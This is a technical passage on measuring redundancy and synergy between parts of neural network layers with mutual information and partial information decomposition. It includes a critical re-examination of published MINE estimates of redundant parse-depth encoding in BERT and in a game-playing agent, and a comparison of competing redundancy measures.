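The third row is the pair of noisy units from the first section. They disagree 18% of the time, so neither is a copy of the other. Their errors are independent, so the units are related only through the target, and R equals I(Z1;Z2), which is 0.32 bits. The second unit still adds 0.21 bits about the target to what the first provides, so a positive excess does not mean that either part is superfluous. Two measurements of the same bit will always have a positive excess if their errors are independent and each is informative.

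R is zero in the last two rows for different reasons. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) discusses both cases. When the target is A and B, each part supplies a different bit, so there is no redundancy or synergy. When the target is A and (B xor C), both parts supply A, so one bit is redundant, and the other bit is available only from the two parts together. The redundancy raises R by 1 and the synergy lowers it by 1. Griffith and Koch point out that the two cancel for every value of the target, so examining the target values one at a time would not reveal either.

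All three mutual informations are the same in these two rows. No formula that uses only I(Z1;S), I(Z2;S) and I(Z;S) can tell the two layers apart, however cleverly it combines them. To see why, suppose that the layer's information consists of four shares: a redundant share that either part provides, a unique share for each part, and a synergistic share that requires both. Then

I(Z1;S) = redundant + unique to Z1,

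I(Z2;S) = redundant + unique to Z2,

I(Z;S) = redundant + unique to Z1 + unique to Z2 + synergistic.

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third leaves

R = redundant − synergistic.

Yu and colleagues note that these equations contain four unknown shares but only three measurable quantities, so the equations alone cannot determine the shares. Separating them requires a further definition, and several competing definitions exist.

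If no share is negative, the equations still set limits. The redundant share is at least R, so a positive R does show redundancy. It is also at most the smaller of I(Z1;S) and I(Z2;S). For the two noisy units, the redundant share is between 0.32 and 0.53 bits, and the synergistic share is between 0 and 0.21 bits. For the last row of the table, the redundant share can be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit, so R = 0 is consistent with anything from no redundancy to all of each part's information being redundant.

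A change in R is ambiguous in the same way. *Behavioural relevance of redundant and synergistic stimulus information between functionally connected neurons* (2023) raises this problem for recordings from the auditory cortex of mice. If R is higher when the animal responds correctly, redundancy may be higher, synergy may be lower, or both. The same three explanations are possible if R rises from one layer of a network to the next.

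Chechik and colleagues tried to separate redundancy from synergy using the second formula for R. They took I(Z1;Z2) as the redundancy and I(Z1;Z2|S) as the synergy, since neither can be negative. This does not work in general, because the two terms measure how the parts are related to each other, and much of that relationship may be irrelevant to S. For example, if each part is a copy of the same random bit, independent of S, both terms equal 1 bit. The layer would then have one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy about S, even though it carries no information about S. The problem does not arise if the parts are independent given S, as Chechik and colleagues assumed.

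### More than two parts

With n parts, the excess is the sum of all the I(Zi;S) minus I(Z;S). Its meaning is less obvious, because information can be available from one part, from several parts separately, or from many combinations of them. This gives 18 kinds of share for three parts and 166 for four.

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, found a way to interpret the sum without computing the shares. They give each share a degree of redundancy, which is the number of individual parts that provide it on their own. A share that three parts provide separately has degree 3, and a share that requires a combination has degree 0. I(Zi;S) is the total of all shares that part i provides alone. Adding up I(Zi;S) over the parts therefore counts each share once for every part that provides it, and dividing by the total information gives the average degree of redundancy:

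r̄ = Σ I(Zi;S) / I(Z;S).

The sizes of the individual shares depend on how we define redundancy, but this average does not. The excess follows from it directly:

R = (r̄ − 1) I(Z;S).

In the formula, R weights redundancy and synergy unequally when there are more than two parts. Information that each of k parts provides on its own adds k − 1 times its size to R. Synergistic information subtracts its size only once, however many parts it requires. Ten copies of one bit therefore add 9 bits to R, which can hide up to 9 bits of synergy elsewhere in the layer.

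Gutknecht and colleagues define a second average, which counts the parts that a share cannot do without. Removing part i loses exactly I(Zi;S | all other parts). Adding this up over the parts counts each share once for every part whose removal would destroy it, so the average degree of vulnerability is

v̄ = Σ I(Zi;S | all other parts) / I(Z;S).

For two parts, r̄ determines v̄. I(Z1;S|Z2) equals I(Z;S) − I(Z2;S), and the same holds with the parts exchanged, so v̄ = 2 − r̄. With three or more parts, the two averages can vary separately. The first three layers in the table are examples from Gutknecht and colleagues, and the last is a simple version of a case they describe in words.

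| Layer with three parts | r̄ | v̄ | R (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part is a copy of the fair bit S | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| The parts are fair bits, and S is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| One part is a copy of S, and the others are unrelated to it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any two parts determine S, but one alone carries no information about it | 0 | 0 | −1.58 |

For the last row, let S and K be independent numbers, each equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. The parts are the remainders of K, K + S and K + 2S after division by 3. Each part alone is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 whatever S is, but the difference between any two parts determines S. The information is entirely synergistic by the measure R, yet we can remove any one part without losing any information about S.

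Gutknecht and colleagues found a similar separation in the Hamming (7,4) code, a standard error-correcting code that adds three check bits to a four-bit message. Each check bit is the exclusive-or of three message bits, so a receiver can repair any single error. The researchers took the seven received bits as the parts and one message bit as the target, and calculated both averages for different rates of random errors.

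Without errors, r̄ is 1, because only the received target bit carries information about the target on its own. But v̄ is 0, because the check bits allow a receiver to reconstruct the target bit if it is lost. R is therefore zero, as it is for a layer with a single copy of S and no backup.

With a few errors, the received target bit is less reliable, and combinations of the other bits help to correct it. More of the information then requires several bits, so r̄ falls below 1. The bits can no longer replace one another perfectly, so v̄ rises. At high error rates the checks fail, the received target bit is again the only useful one, and both averages approach 1. Between these extremes, r̄ starts to rise again before v̄ peaks, so both increase over a range of error rates, which could not happen if redundancy and vulnerability were opposites.

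The number of parts also affects how much redundancy a given r̄ implies. If no share is negative, Gutknecht and colleagues show that the redundant shares make up at least (r̄ − 1)/(n − 1) of the total. An r̄ of 2 means that all the information is redundant if there are two parts, and at least half of it if there are three. With 101 parts, as little as 1% could be redundant. This happens if every part provides the same 1% of the information and each remaining share is available from only one part.

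### How the division of the layer changes the result

The sign of R can depend on how we divide the layer into parts. Suppose a layer has four units, containing B, C and two copies of A, and the target is again the pair (A, B xor C). The whole layer carries 2 bits about the target, and the following table shows some of the ways to divide it.

| Division | Sum of the parts' information (bits) | R (bits) |
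|---|---|---|
| B and C / A and A | 1 + 1 | 0 |
| A and B / A and C | 1 + 1 | 0 |
| A, B and C / A | 2 + 1 | 1 |
| A, A and B / C | 1 + 0 | −1 |
| Four single units | 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 | 0 |

The network is the same in each of these rows. In the first division, both copies of A are in the same half, so there is redundancy within that half but none between the halves. In the second, the halves share A but have to be combined to obtain B xor C. Both divisions give R = 0. Gutknecht and colleagues use the same four units to show what their averages can hide. For the single units, r̄ and v̄ are both 1, the same as for a layer in which one unit carries everything. They suggest also evaluating groups of units chosen for theoretical reasons.

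The rows of the table are related because dividing the parts further adds the excess within each original part to the existing excess. For example, ten copies of one bit, split into two halves of five, have an excess of 1 bit. Dividing each half into single units adds 5 − 1 = 4 bits, so the excess for single units is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 bits. Because R depends on how finely a layer is divided, it should not be compared between layers that have been divided into different numbers of parts. Gutknecht and colleagues avoided this problem in a digit-recognition network by comparing three hidden layers of five units each. In all ten runs, r̄ at the end of training was lower in the first of these layers than in the two deeper ones.

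Another option is to compute R for pairs of parts and average the results, which requires measuring the information in only two parts at a time. Yu and colleagues did this for the feature maps of image-recognition networks (a feature map is the output of one filter across the whole image), with the input image as the target. But pairs can miss redundancy in larger groups. Suppose the target is B and C, and the three parts are B, C and B xor C. Each part carries 1 bit and any two together carry 2, so R is zero for every pair. For all three parts, R is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, and any one of them can be dropped without losing information. Chechik and colleagues encountered this problem when they measured the information in single spikes and found significant redundancy only in groups of more than ten cells.

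Measuring single units without measuring the whole layer can also mislead. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) reduced each unit's activation to one of two levels and measured its information about the class. In networks trained on images of digits and clothing, units in deeper layers tended to carry more of this information. The whole layer's information cannot increase with depth in these networks, so Amjad and colleagues suggested that deeper units are more redundant.

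The argument shows that r̄ rises between layers of the same width, but r̄ can rise because synergy has fallen, with no redundancy at either layer's output. An earlier example had two units, A and B, followed by two ReLU units that compute max(0, A − B) and max(0, B − A), with A xor B as the target. The units' separate information adds up to 0 bits in the first layer and 0.62 bits in the second, while each whole layer carries 1 bit. R rises from −1 to −0.38 but is still negative. The second layer makes some of the information available from single units, which is also how Amjad and colleagues describe the change they saw. The sum establishes redundancy only if it exceeds the information in the whole layer.

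Even with two parts of fixed size, R depends on the coordinates in which the network represents its features. Suppose S is a fair bit, Z1 is a unit that outputs 1 or −1 depending on S, and Z2 is a unit that always outputs 0. Then R = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 bits. Rotating the vector (Z1, Z2) by 45 degrees spreads the feature across both units, so that both output 0.71 for one value of S and −0.71 for the other. Each unit now determines S, so R = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

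The rotation does not change the information in the whole layer. It need not change what the network does either. If the next step multiplies the activations by a weight matrix, we can build the reverse rotation into that matrix. Two networks with identical outputs for every input can therefore have different values of R. A rotation of 1 degree would have the same effect on R as one of 45 degrees, since the second unit would still determine S exactly, even though its output would never exceed 0.018. The division into parts means more if the network treats the parts separately, for example by applying a non-linear function to each unit.

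Exact values cause a final difficulty in ordinary networks with continuous activations. If each half of a layer gives every input in a finite dataset a different activation pattern, each half carries as much information about any target as the whole layer does. The excess then equals that information, which is its maximum, whether or not the network has been trained. A single tanh unit may distinguish all the inputs, and if every unit does, r̄ equals the number of units and v̄ is zero. Any smaller measured excess for such a layer must come from the limits of the probe or estimator.

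Gutknecht and colleagues avoided this by using networks whose activations were limited to eight discrete levels. During both training and measurement, the networks randomly rounded each activation to one of the two nearest levels. The main trends were the same with six and ten levels.

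## From estimates to a claim of redundancy: the BERT measurement tested

Researchers can calculate R exactly if they limit activations to a few levels, but BERT and most other networks have continuous activations, so all three terms have to be estimated. Mycal Tucker and co-authors published two such measurements in 2022, one on BERT and one on a game-playing agent. They concluded in each case that the network encodes a property redundantly.

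Researchers sometimes change a layer's activations until a probe reads a different parse of the sentence, then check whether the model's output changes too. The measurements were meant to explain the puzzling result where the output stays the same. The model may not use the parse at all, or the layer may contain the parse twice, with the probe reading one copy and the later layers using the other.

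### The two measurements

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, studied three versions of BERT: the original model, one further trained to answer questions, and one further trained in inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. They split the 768 activations for each word at the fourth layer into the first 384 and the last 384. They then used MINE to estimate the information in each half, and in the whole vector, about the word's parse depth. The data were the first 5,000 examples of the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with hand-checked parses. They trained the critic in batches of 32 for 50 passes through the data.

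In *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents to play a game on a 5×5 grid. One agent, the "parent", had to reach a stationary "child" without hitting an obstacle, and each cell had a 10% chance of containing one. The parent's network passed a hidden state of 128 activations from each turn to the next. The target property was which of the eight cells around the parent contained obstacles. The researchers again compared the two halves of the vector with the whole.

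The table gives both sets of estimates in nats. The BERT study only checked whether the estimates for the two halves added up to more than the estimate for the whole, so its values of R are calculated here from those estimates. The last column gives the largest R the estimates allow, which is the information in the less informative half.

| Network | First half | Second half | Whole | R | Largest possible R |
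|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| BERT, question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| BERT, inference | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Game-playing agent | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

All four values of R are within 0.1 nats of the maximum. If the estimates are right, the less informative half has almost no information about the target that the other half lacks. The more informative half can still have information that the less informative one lacks. In the original BERT, the second half adds 0.5 nats to the first, while the first adds only 0.1 to the second.

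The agent study also reports, without giving figures, a positive R for other targets, including the child's location and, in a driving simulation, whether another car was near the junction.

### The argument for redundancy

The reasoning in both papers has three steps:

1. Each estimate is close to the true mutual information.
2. The estimates for the two halves add up to more than the estimate for the whole.
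3. The true values therefore do so too, and the network encodes the property redundantly.

The second step is arithmetic. The third is sound in a weak sense. If no share of the information is negative, a positive true R implies some redundancy, but not that the layer contains two copies. The BERT study illustrates its hypothesis with a vector made of two identical copies of the parse, but two noisy readings of the same property would also give a positive R.

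Most of the argument therefore depends on the first step. Tucker and colleagues support it by describing MINE as "a conservative but tight estimate" and reporting that the estimates for BERT had standard deviations below 0.2 nats over five trials. The agent study goes further, stating that its result "proves that the information is encoded redundantly".

### How the errors combine

Let e1, e2 and e be the errors in the estimates for the two halves and the whole, each counted as positive if the estimate is too high. The estimated excess is then

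R̂ = R + e1 + e2 − e.

If all three errors are equal, R̂ is wrong by the same amount as each estimate. If all three estimates are the same fraction of their true values, R̂ is that fraction of R and has the right sign. The sign can be wrong when the estimate for the whole layer has a different kind of error from the estimates for the halves. This difference is likely because the whole layer has twice as many units as each half and often more information.

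As with probe scores, underestimating the whole makes R̂ too high, so three valid lower bounds do not give a lower bound on R. The table shows three cases in which the true R is zero but R̂ is not.

| Case | True values (halves, whole) | Estimates (halves, whole) | R̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent halves, estimator exact up to a maximum of ln 128 | 4, 4, 8 | 4, 4, 4.85 | 3.15 |
| Unrelated target with ten equally frequent classes, critic has memorised its training pairs | 0, 0, 0 | 2.30, 2.30, 2.30 | 2.30 |
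| Unrelated target with ten classes, two units with eight levels each, counting on 1,000 examples | 0, 0, 0 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.28 | −0.22 |

The first case describes InfoNCE with 128 candidates. MINE has no fixed maximum, but in McAllester and Stratos's Gaussian tests it also missed a larger share of large values.

In the second case, every estimate reaches the entropy of the target, so R̂ does too. The third case follows from the bias formula for counting, which gives a bias of 7 × 9 / 2,000 = 0.03 nats for each unit and 63 × 9 / 2,000 = 0.28 nats for the pair, so counting can hide real redundancy.

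Repeating the measurement with new random seeds would not reveal any of these errors, because the estimators in the table would give roughly the same wrong answer every time. For BERT, standard deviations below 0.2 imply that R̂ has a standard error of at most about 0.15 over five trials, if the errors in the three estimates are independent. An R̂ of 2.1 is therefore far too large to be chance, but that does not rule out the errors described above.

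The agent study measured five separately trained teams, with standard deviations below 0.1. These deviations reflect differences between networks as well as between runs of the critic, but all five measurements would share any bias in MINE.

### Whether the BERT estimates are possible

Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the target, and neither paper compares its estimates with that limit. Published statistics on parse depth make the comparison possible for BERT. An estimate of 2.8 nats can be correct only if there are at least 17 different depths, because 16 equally common depths have an entropy of only 2.77 nats. In real text some depths are more common than others, so the estimate requires more than 17.

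Jing and Liu (2015), in *Mean Hierarchical Distance*, measured depth in 48,647 sentences from the Penn Treebank's *Wall Street Journal* section. They counted the links between each word and the root of its sentence, and found an average of 3.41. A known average limits the entropy. Among all distributions over the depths 0, 1, 2 and so on with average m, the geometric distribution has the highest entropy, which is

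(m + 1) ln(m + 1) − m ln m.

With m = 3.41, this limit is 2.36 nats. Seven of the nine BERT estimates exceed it by 0.2 to 0.4 nats. The question-answering model's R of 2.7 nats is also impossible under this limit, because R cannot exceed the information in either half.

The real limit is probably lower still. The geometric distribution puts 23% of words at depth 0, but only the root of each sentence has depth 0, and the sentences averaged about 24 words. If one word in 24 has depth 0 and the others have an average depth of 3.41, the highest possible entropy is about 2.15 nats, which all nine estimates exceed.

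This comparison is inexact because Jing and Liu left out punctuation and used a different annotation scheme from the one usual in BERT probing. They also averaged over sentences, which gives too little weight to the deeper words of long sentences. But even under the looser limit, reaching 2.8 nats would require an average depth of about 5.5. Jing and Liu found that a sentence's average depth rises by about 0.09 per extra word. At that rate, an average of 5.5 over words would require sentence lengths to have a standard deviation of about 24 words, as large as the mean length.

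Depths are similar under another annotation scheme, Stanford dependencies. Niu, Wang and Liu (2021), in *The properties of rare and complex syntactic constructions in English*, used it to analyse children's stories and a mixture of other English texts. In every group of sentences, depth 2 was the most common, accounting for roughly 20 to 30% of words. Frequencies fell sharply beyond that, and the deepest words were about 16 links from the root. The average depth was between 2.2 and 3.7, depending on the corpus and sentence length. Even an average of 3.7 limits the entropy of depth to at most 2.43 nats.

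So at least some of the BERT estimates are probably too high, if the target was the depth of a single word, as the paper describes. One possible cause is the small batch. Suppose there are ten equally common depths, with an entropy of 2.30 nats, and the critic gives a score of 10 to every pair with the right depth and 0 to every other pair. We compute the Donsker–Varadhan formula separately for each batch of 32 real and 32 shuffled pairs, then average the results.

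In about 3.4% of batches, no shuffled pair has the right depth by chance, so the formula gives 10 nats. In the others, it gives ln(32/k), where k is the number of shuffled pairs that happen to match. The average over all batches is 2.66 nats, which is 0.36 above the entropy. If the critic's high score is 20 instead of 10, the average rises to 3.00. Training adjusts the critic to raise this average, so the critic can learn to inflate the estimate. Using thousands of shuffled pairs inside a single logarithm would almost remove the error.

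Memorisation may also have contributed. The critic that Tucker and colleagues describe has about 1.2 million weights and was trained on each of the 5,000 examples 50 times. They stopped training when the estimates appeared to have converged, and they mention no separate test data for this measurement. But memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a critic that had memorised every pair would give the same estimate for both halves, and in two of the three models the halves differ by 0.4 nats.

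### A missing logarithm

The appendix to the BERT study prints the bound that MINE maximises as

E_joint[T] − E_shuffled[e^T],

with no logarithm in front of the second average. This is still a valid lower bound, but it is a loose one. The NWJ bound, which McAllester and Stratos also quote, has the same two terms plus 1. The best critic brings the NWJ bound up to the true mutual information, so the printed formula can reach at most the true value minus 1 nat.

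If the code used the printed formula, each published estimate would be one nat too low. The corrected values for the original BERT would be 3.2, 3.6 and 3.7, and R would rise from 2.1 to 3.1. The highest estimate for any of the models would become 3.8 nats, which requires at least 45 different depths. The missing logarithm therefore can't explain why the estimates are too high, and it seems more likely to be a printing error than a description of the code. Running the code with shuffled targets would help settle this, since on new data the correct formula should give about 0 and the printed one about −1.

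### A test that does not measure the whole layer

Since underestimating the whole is what makes R̂ falsely high, a safer test replaces that estimate with the entropy of the target, which the whole can never exceed. If L1 and L2 are valid lower bounds on the information in the two halves, then

R ≥ L1 + L2 − H(S).

Underestimating the halves can now only make the result too low.

Probes can supply both lower bounds. If C1 and C2 are the cross-entropies of two probes on new examples, one for each half, then L1 = H(S) − C1 and L2 = H(S) − C2, and the bound becomes

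R ≥ H(S) − C1 − C2.

The layer must encode the target redundantly if the two cross-entropies add up to less than the target's entropy. For example, with ten equally common classes and cross-entropies of 0.5 and 0.6 nats, R is at least 1.2 nats. The researcher should subtract a margin for each probe's sampling error from this lower bound.

The test misses some redundancy. Two units that each copy a fair bit with an independent 10% error rate have an R of 0.32 bits, but the bound guarantees only 0.53 + 0.53 − 1 = 0.06. If the error rate is 20%, the true R is 0.10 bits and the bound is −0.44, so the test does not detect the redundancy. The bound is positive only if the amounts of information in the two halves, measured separately, add up to more than the target's entropy.

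We can't insert the BERT estimates into this formula because at least some of them appear to exceed H(S), so they are not valid lower bounds. But we can calculate how far off they would have to be for R to be zero or negative. For the original model, the halves add up to 4.8 nats and the entropy is at most about 2.36, so the estimates for the halves would have to be too high by a total of more than 2.4 nats. For the question-answering and inference models, the totals are 3.1 and 2.6.

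An excess of a few tenths of a nat, as in the batch example, would not be enough, because a critic that had memorised much of its training data could produce an error that large. The BERT result is therefore plausible, but the published figures do not establish it. Training one probe on each half and testing both on new sentences could establish it.

The agent's target has a different limit. If each of the eight cells contains an obstacle with probability 0.1, the entropy of one cell is 0.325 nats and that of all eight is at most 2.6. The bound is

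0.7 + 0.7 − 2.6 = −1.2 nats,

so it does not show redundancy. (If cells beyond the edge of the grid count as blocked, the entropy may be higher and the bound weaker.) For R to be zero, the whole hidden state would need to contain 1.4 nats instead of the estimated 0.8. That would be a large error for MINE at such low values, but the published results do not rule it out.

The estimate of 0.8 nats may also be too low, because it is less than a third of the maximum even though the parent's network receives the surrounding cells as input on every turn. The hidden state may discard most of this information, since the parent only needs information about obstacles in its path. The critic may also have failed to find it.

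The test would be more useful for the driving simulation. Whether another car is near the junction is a yes-or-no question, so the answer has at most 0.69 nats of entropy. Lower bounds above 0.35 nats for each half would show redundancy.

### Controls for a redundancy measurement

The simplest control is to train the critic or probe on one set of examples and measure the information on another. For parse depth, the researcher should put all the words of a sentence in the same set. BERT mixes information between the words of a sentence, so a critic trained on some of them has an unfair advantage on the rest.

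Another control is to shuffle the targets and repeat the whole procedure, including the training. All three true values are then zero, and so is the true R. If the estimates are 0.3 nats for each half and 0.3 for the whole, the method gives an R of 0.3 nats when it should give zero. Passing this test doesn't rule out errors at higher values. The independent halves with 4 nats each would give a false R of 3.15 even if the same estimator returned zero for shuffled targets.

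Researchers therefore also need cases where the true value is known and well above zero. In the teaching slides *Mutual Information estimator*, Fleuret uses pairs of handwritten digit images for which the true value is the entropy of the class. With four kinds of digit, that is about 2.00 bits. The estimate was 0.40 bits after one pass through the data and 1.56 after five, so stopping too early would have given a value much too low.

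A test of redundancy needs an artificial layer whose R is also known. The table describes three such layers, with values in nats. In each, the target S has 16 equally likely values, so the whole layer's information about S is ln 16, close to the BERT estimates.

| First half encodes | Second half encodes | First half's information | Second half's information | Whole layer's information | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
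| The first two binary digits of S | The last two binary digits of S | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 0 |
| S | S | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| A random number K from 0 to 15 | The remainder of K + S after division by 16 | 0 | 0 | 2.77 | −2.77 |

To make the layers resemble BERT, we could assign each encoded value its own random vector of 384 activations and add a little noise. We would then run the estimator with the same number of examples, batch size and critic as in the real measurement. If the estimator gives a clearly positive R for the first layer, it cannot support a claim of redundancy in BERT.

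The whole layer also has twice as many activations as either half. To remove this difference, we can measure the first half together with a second half taken from another example chosen at random. The critic then receives 768 activations in both cases, but the second half carries no information about the target. If the estimate is noticeably lower than for the first half alone, the critic performs worse on long inputs, and its estimate for the whole layer may be too low for the same reason.

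Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing is a related check. We would train one probe on the first half of a layer and another on the whole layer, and the difference in their performance would estimate what the second half adds. A small difference could mean that the second half repeats the first, or that the probe failed to use the extra activations. Applying the same probes to the artificial layers would help distinguish these explanations, because there we know how much the second half should add. In the third layer, it should add 2.77 nats.

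Even an accurate R may depend on how the researcher divides the layer. Tucker and co-authors used the first and last halves of the vector in both papers, and acknowledged in both that other divisions could describe the redundancy better. Repeating the measurement with many random divisions into two groups of 384 units would show whether the result depends on the order of the units. Measuring smaller groups would also be useful, because if each half of a layer already contains nearly all the available information, R is close to its maximum and only smaller groups can show how widely the network spreads the property.

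An untrained copy of the network is also a useful comparison, because the exact R can be at its maximum even with random weights. A claim that BERT learned to encode depth redundantly therefore requires a larger R for the trained BERT than for a randomly initialised one, measured with the same probes and data.

Some later work uses parts of this approach. The 2026 study of protein language models by Rahimimovassagh and colleagues compared several ways of shuffling and tested its critics on hidden signals of known strength, but did not measure redundancy between halves of a layer. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* looks for where a representation encodes a grammatical property, and reports tighter estimates of mutual information than two earlier probes of this kind. If such estimates are valid lower bounds, researchers could use them for L1 and L2, and tighter values would let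 the entropy test detect smaller amounts of redundancy.

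## Competing definitions of redundant information

If no share is negative, the three mutual informations for a layer and its two parts set limits on the redundancy, but they do not determine the four shares (redundant, unique to Z1, unique to Z2 and synergistic). Once we settle the size of the redundant share, subtraction gives the others:

unique to Z1 = I(Z1;S) − redundant,

unique to Z2 = I(Z2;S) − redundant,

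synergistic = I(Z;S) − I(Z1;S) − I(Z2;S) + redundant.

So the problem is to define one number. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* and find no general agreement on which is best.

### Williams and Beer's framework

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced the scheme that most of these approaches use, partial information decomposition or PID. It starts with a function I∩, which takes a collection of groups of parts and returns the information about S that every group in the collection provides. In a layer with three parts, for example, I∩(Z1; Z2Z3) is the information we can get either from Z1 alone or from Z2 and Z3 together. Williams and Beer required I∩ to obey three axioms:

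- **Symmetry.** The order of the groups makes no difference.
- **Self-redundancy.** For a single group, I∩ is the group's ordinary mutual information with S.
- **Monotonicity.** Adding a group to the collection never increases I∩, and leaves it unchanged if the new group contains a group that is already there.

Self-redundancy connects I∩ to Shannon's theory. Monotonicity orders the collections, from information that every single part provides to information that requires the whole layer. The value of I∩ for a collection includes everything lower in the order, so we find each share by working upwards and subtracting what we have already counted. With two parts, this gives the subtractions above, with I∩(Z1; Z2) as the redundant share.

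Finn and Lizier (2018) point out in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* that this structure does not determine how large the shares are. Calculating their sizes requires a formula for I∩. Williams and Beer supplied one, but other researchers accepted their framework much more readily than their formula.

### Three measures of redundancy

Williams and Beer's own measure, I_min, compares the parts separately for each value of the target. The information that Z1 gives about a particular value s is

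I(S=s; Z1) = Σ p(z1|s) log [ p(s|z1) / p(s) ],

where the sum runs over the values of Z1. This is how much observing Z1 raises the log-probability of s, on average, when s is the true value. For each s, we take whichever part gives less, then average over the values of S:

I_min = Σ p(s) min { I(S=s; Z1), I(S=s; Z2) }.

In an example from their paper, S is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. Z1 is 1 only when S is 2, and Z2 is 1 only when S is 1. When S is 2, Z1 identifies it, which gives log₂ 3 or 1.58 bits, while Z2 only rules out the value 1, which gives 0.58 bits. When S is 1, the two amounts are swapped. When S is 0, each part rules out one value and gives 0.58 bits. The smaller amount is 0.58 bits for every value of S, so I_min is 0.58 bits.

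A simpler measure ignores the individual values and takes the smaller of the two mutual informations:

redundant = min { I(Z1;S), I(Z2;S) }.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe the minimum measure as a common choice. In the example, each part carries 0.92 bits, so this measure gives 0.92 bits of redundancy. It is never lower than I_min, and it always assigns no unique information to the less informative part.

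Nils Bertschinger and co-authors published a third measure in 2014, which Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, apply to language models. It defines unique information first. Keep the joint distribution of S and Z1, and the joint distribution of S and Z2, but allow the relationship between Z1 and Z2 to change. Among all the distributions Q that fit this description, find the one in which Z1 adds the least to Z2:

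unique to Z1 = min I_Q(Z1;S|Z2).

The redundancy is I(Z1;S) minus this amount.

The minimisation has a practical meaning. If the unique information of Z1 is zero, there is a distribution Q in which Z1 gives no further information about S once we know Z2. We could then imitate Z1 by adding randomness to Z2, without looking at S, and the imitation would have the same relationship to S as the real Z1. Someone who sees only Z2 could therefore do at least as well as someone who sees only Z1 in any decision that depends on S.

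In the example with three values, S determines both parts, so only the actual distribution fits and there is nothing to minimise. Two-thirds of the time Z2 is 0, which leaves S equally likely to be 0 or 2, and Z1 determines which. Z1's unique information is therefore 0.67 bits, and the redundancy is only 0.92 − 0.67 = 0.25 bits.

The three measures therefore define "the same information" differently. The minimum measure compares the total amount of information in each part, I_min compares the amount about each value of the target, and Bertschinger's measure depends on whether one part could replace the other.

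### Two independent bits

The best-known disagreement is about a layer from an earlier table. Its parts are two independent fair bits, A and B, the target is the pair (A, B), and R is zero.

Whichever of the four values S has, each part halves the number of possibilities, so I_min is 1 bit. The minimum measure is also 1 bit. Both measures therefore give the layer 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. Under Bertschinger's measure, each part has 1 bit of unique information and there is no redundancy or synergy, because A still provides a full bit once we know B.

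As Liardi and colleagues recount, Malte Harder and co-authors objected to I_min because the two bits are independent, so it is odd to say that they provide the same information. If one person knows the first digit of a door code and another knows the second, they know equal amounts but different things. To exclude such results, Harder and co-authors proposed an identity axiom, which requires the redundancy to equal the mutual information between the parts when the target is simply the pair of them. Here that mutual information is zero.

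The defence begins with a principle that most researchers accept, that renaming the values of a variable should not change its information. Suppose we rename the four values of the target from 00, 01, 10 and 11 to north, east, south and west. Then Z1 = 0 means "north or east" and Z2 = 0 means "north or south". The target no longer has a first and a second component for the parts to give information about separately. Both observations also rule out west, so the parts have something in common.

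This shows that the intuition behind the objection depends partly on how we write the target. But it doesn't justify a whole bit of redundancy. Abdullah Makkeh and co-authors built a measure in 2021 on what the parts jointly rule out, called shared exclusions. For observed values z1 and z2, it is

log [ p(s | Z1 = z1 or Z2 = z2) / p(s) ],

averaged over all cases. Here it rules out one value in four, so the probability of the true value rises from 1/4 to 1/3, and the redundancy is log₂ (4/3), or 0.42 bits. Bertschinger's measure doesn't depend on the names of the values either, and it gives zero. So the principle of renaming is compatible with at least three different answers. If the question is whether a network stores the same thing twice, the objection seems to me of more weight than the defence, because neither bit can stand in for the other.

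### A logical AND

If the target S is instead A AND B, with the same two bits, S is 1 only when both bits are 1. This happens a quarter of the time, so the entropy of S is 0.81 bits. If A is 0, S must be 0, and if A is 1, S is equally likely to be either value, so knowing A leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about S. The same is true of B. Each part therefore carries 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits about S, and R is 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.81 = −0.19 bits.

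This time all three measures give 0.31 bits of redundancy. A and B have the same relationship to S, so they provide equal amounts of information about each value of S. For Bertschinger's measure, we can choose a distribution Q in which A and B are always equal, without changing how either one relates to S. Under Q, knowing both adds nothing to knowing one, so neither has unique information.

| Target S | Measure | Redundant (bits) | Unique to each part (bits) | Synergistic (bits) |
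|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | I_min | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0, 1 or 2 | Minimum | 0.92 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0, 1 or 2 | Bertschinger | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0 |
| The pair (A, B) | I_min | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The pair (A, B) | Minimum | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The pair (A, B) | Bertschinger | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A AND B | All three | 0.31 | 0 | 0.5 |

Parts can be redundant even when they are independent. Riedl and Rosas distinguish source redundancy, which comes from a correlation between the parts, from mechanistic redundancy, which comes from the way the target depends on them. The parts of the AND are independent, so they have only mechanistic redundancy. A 0 in either part guarantees that S is 0.

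The same thing happens with the two noisy copies of a fair bit from earlier sections. Both copies have the same relationship to S, so all three measures give the highest possible redundancy, 0.53 bits, even though the copies make independent errors and R is only 0.32 bits.

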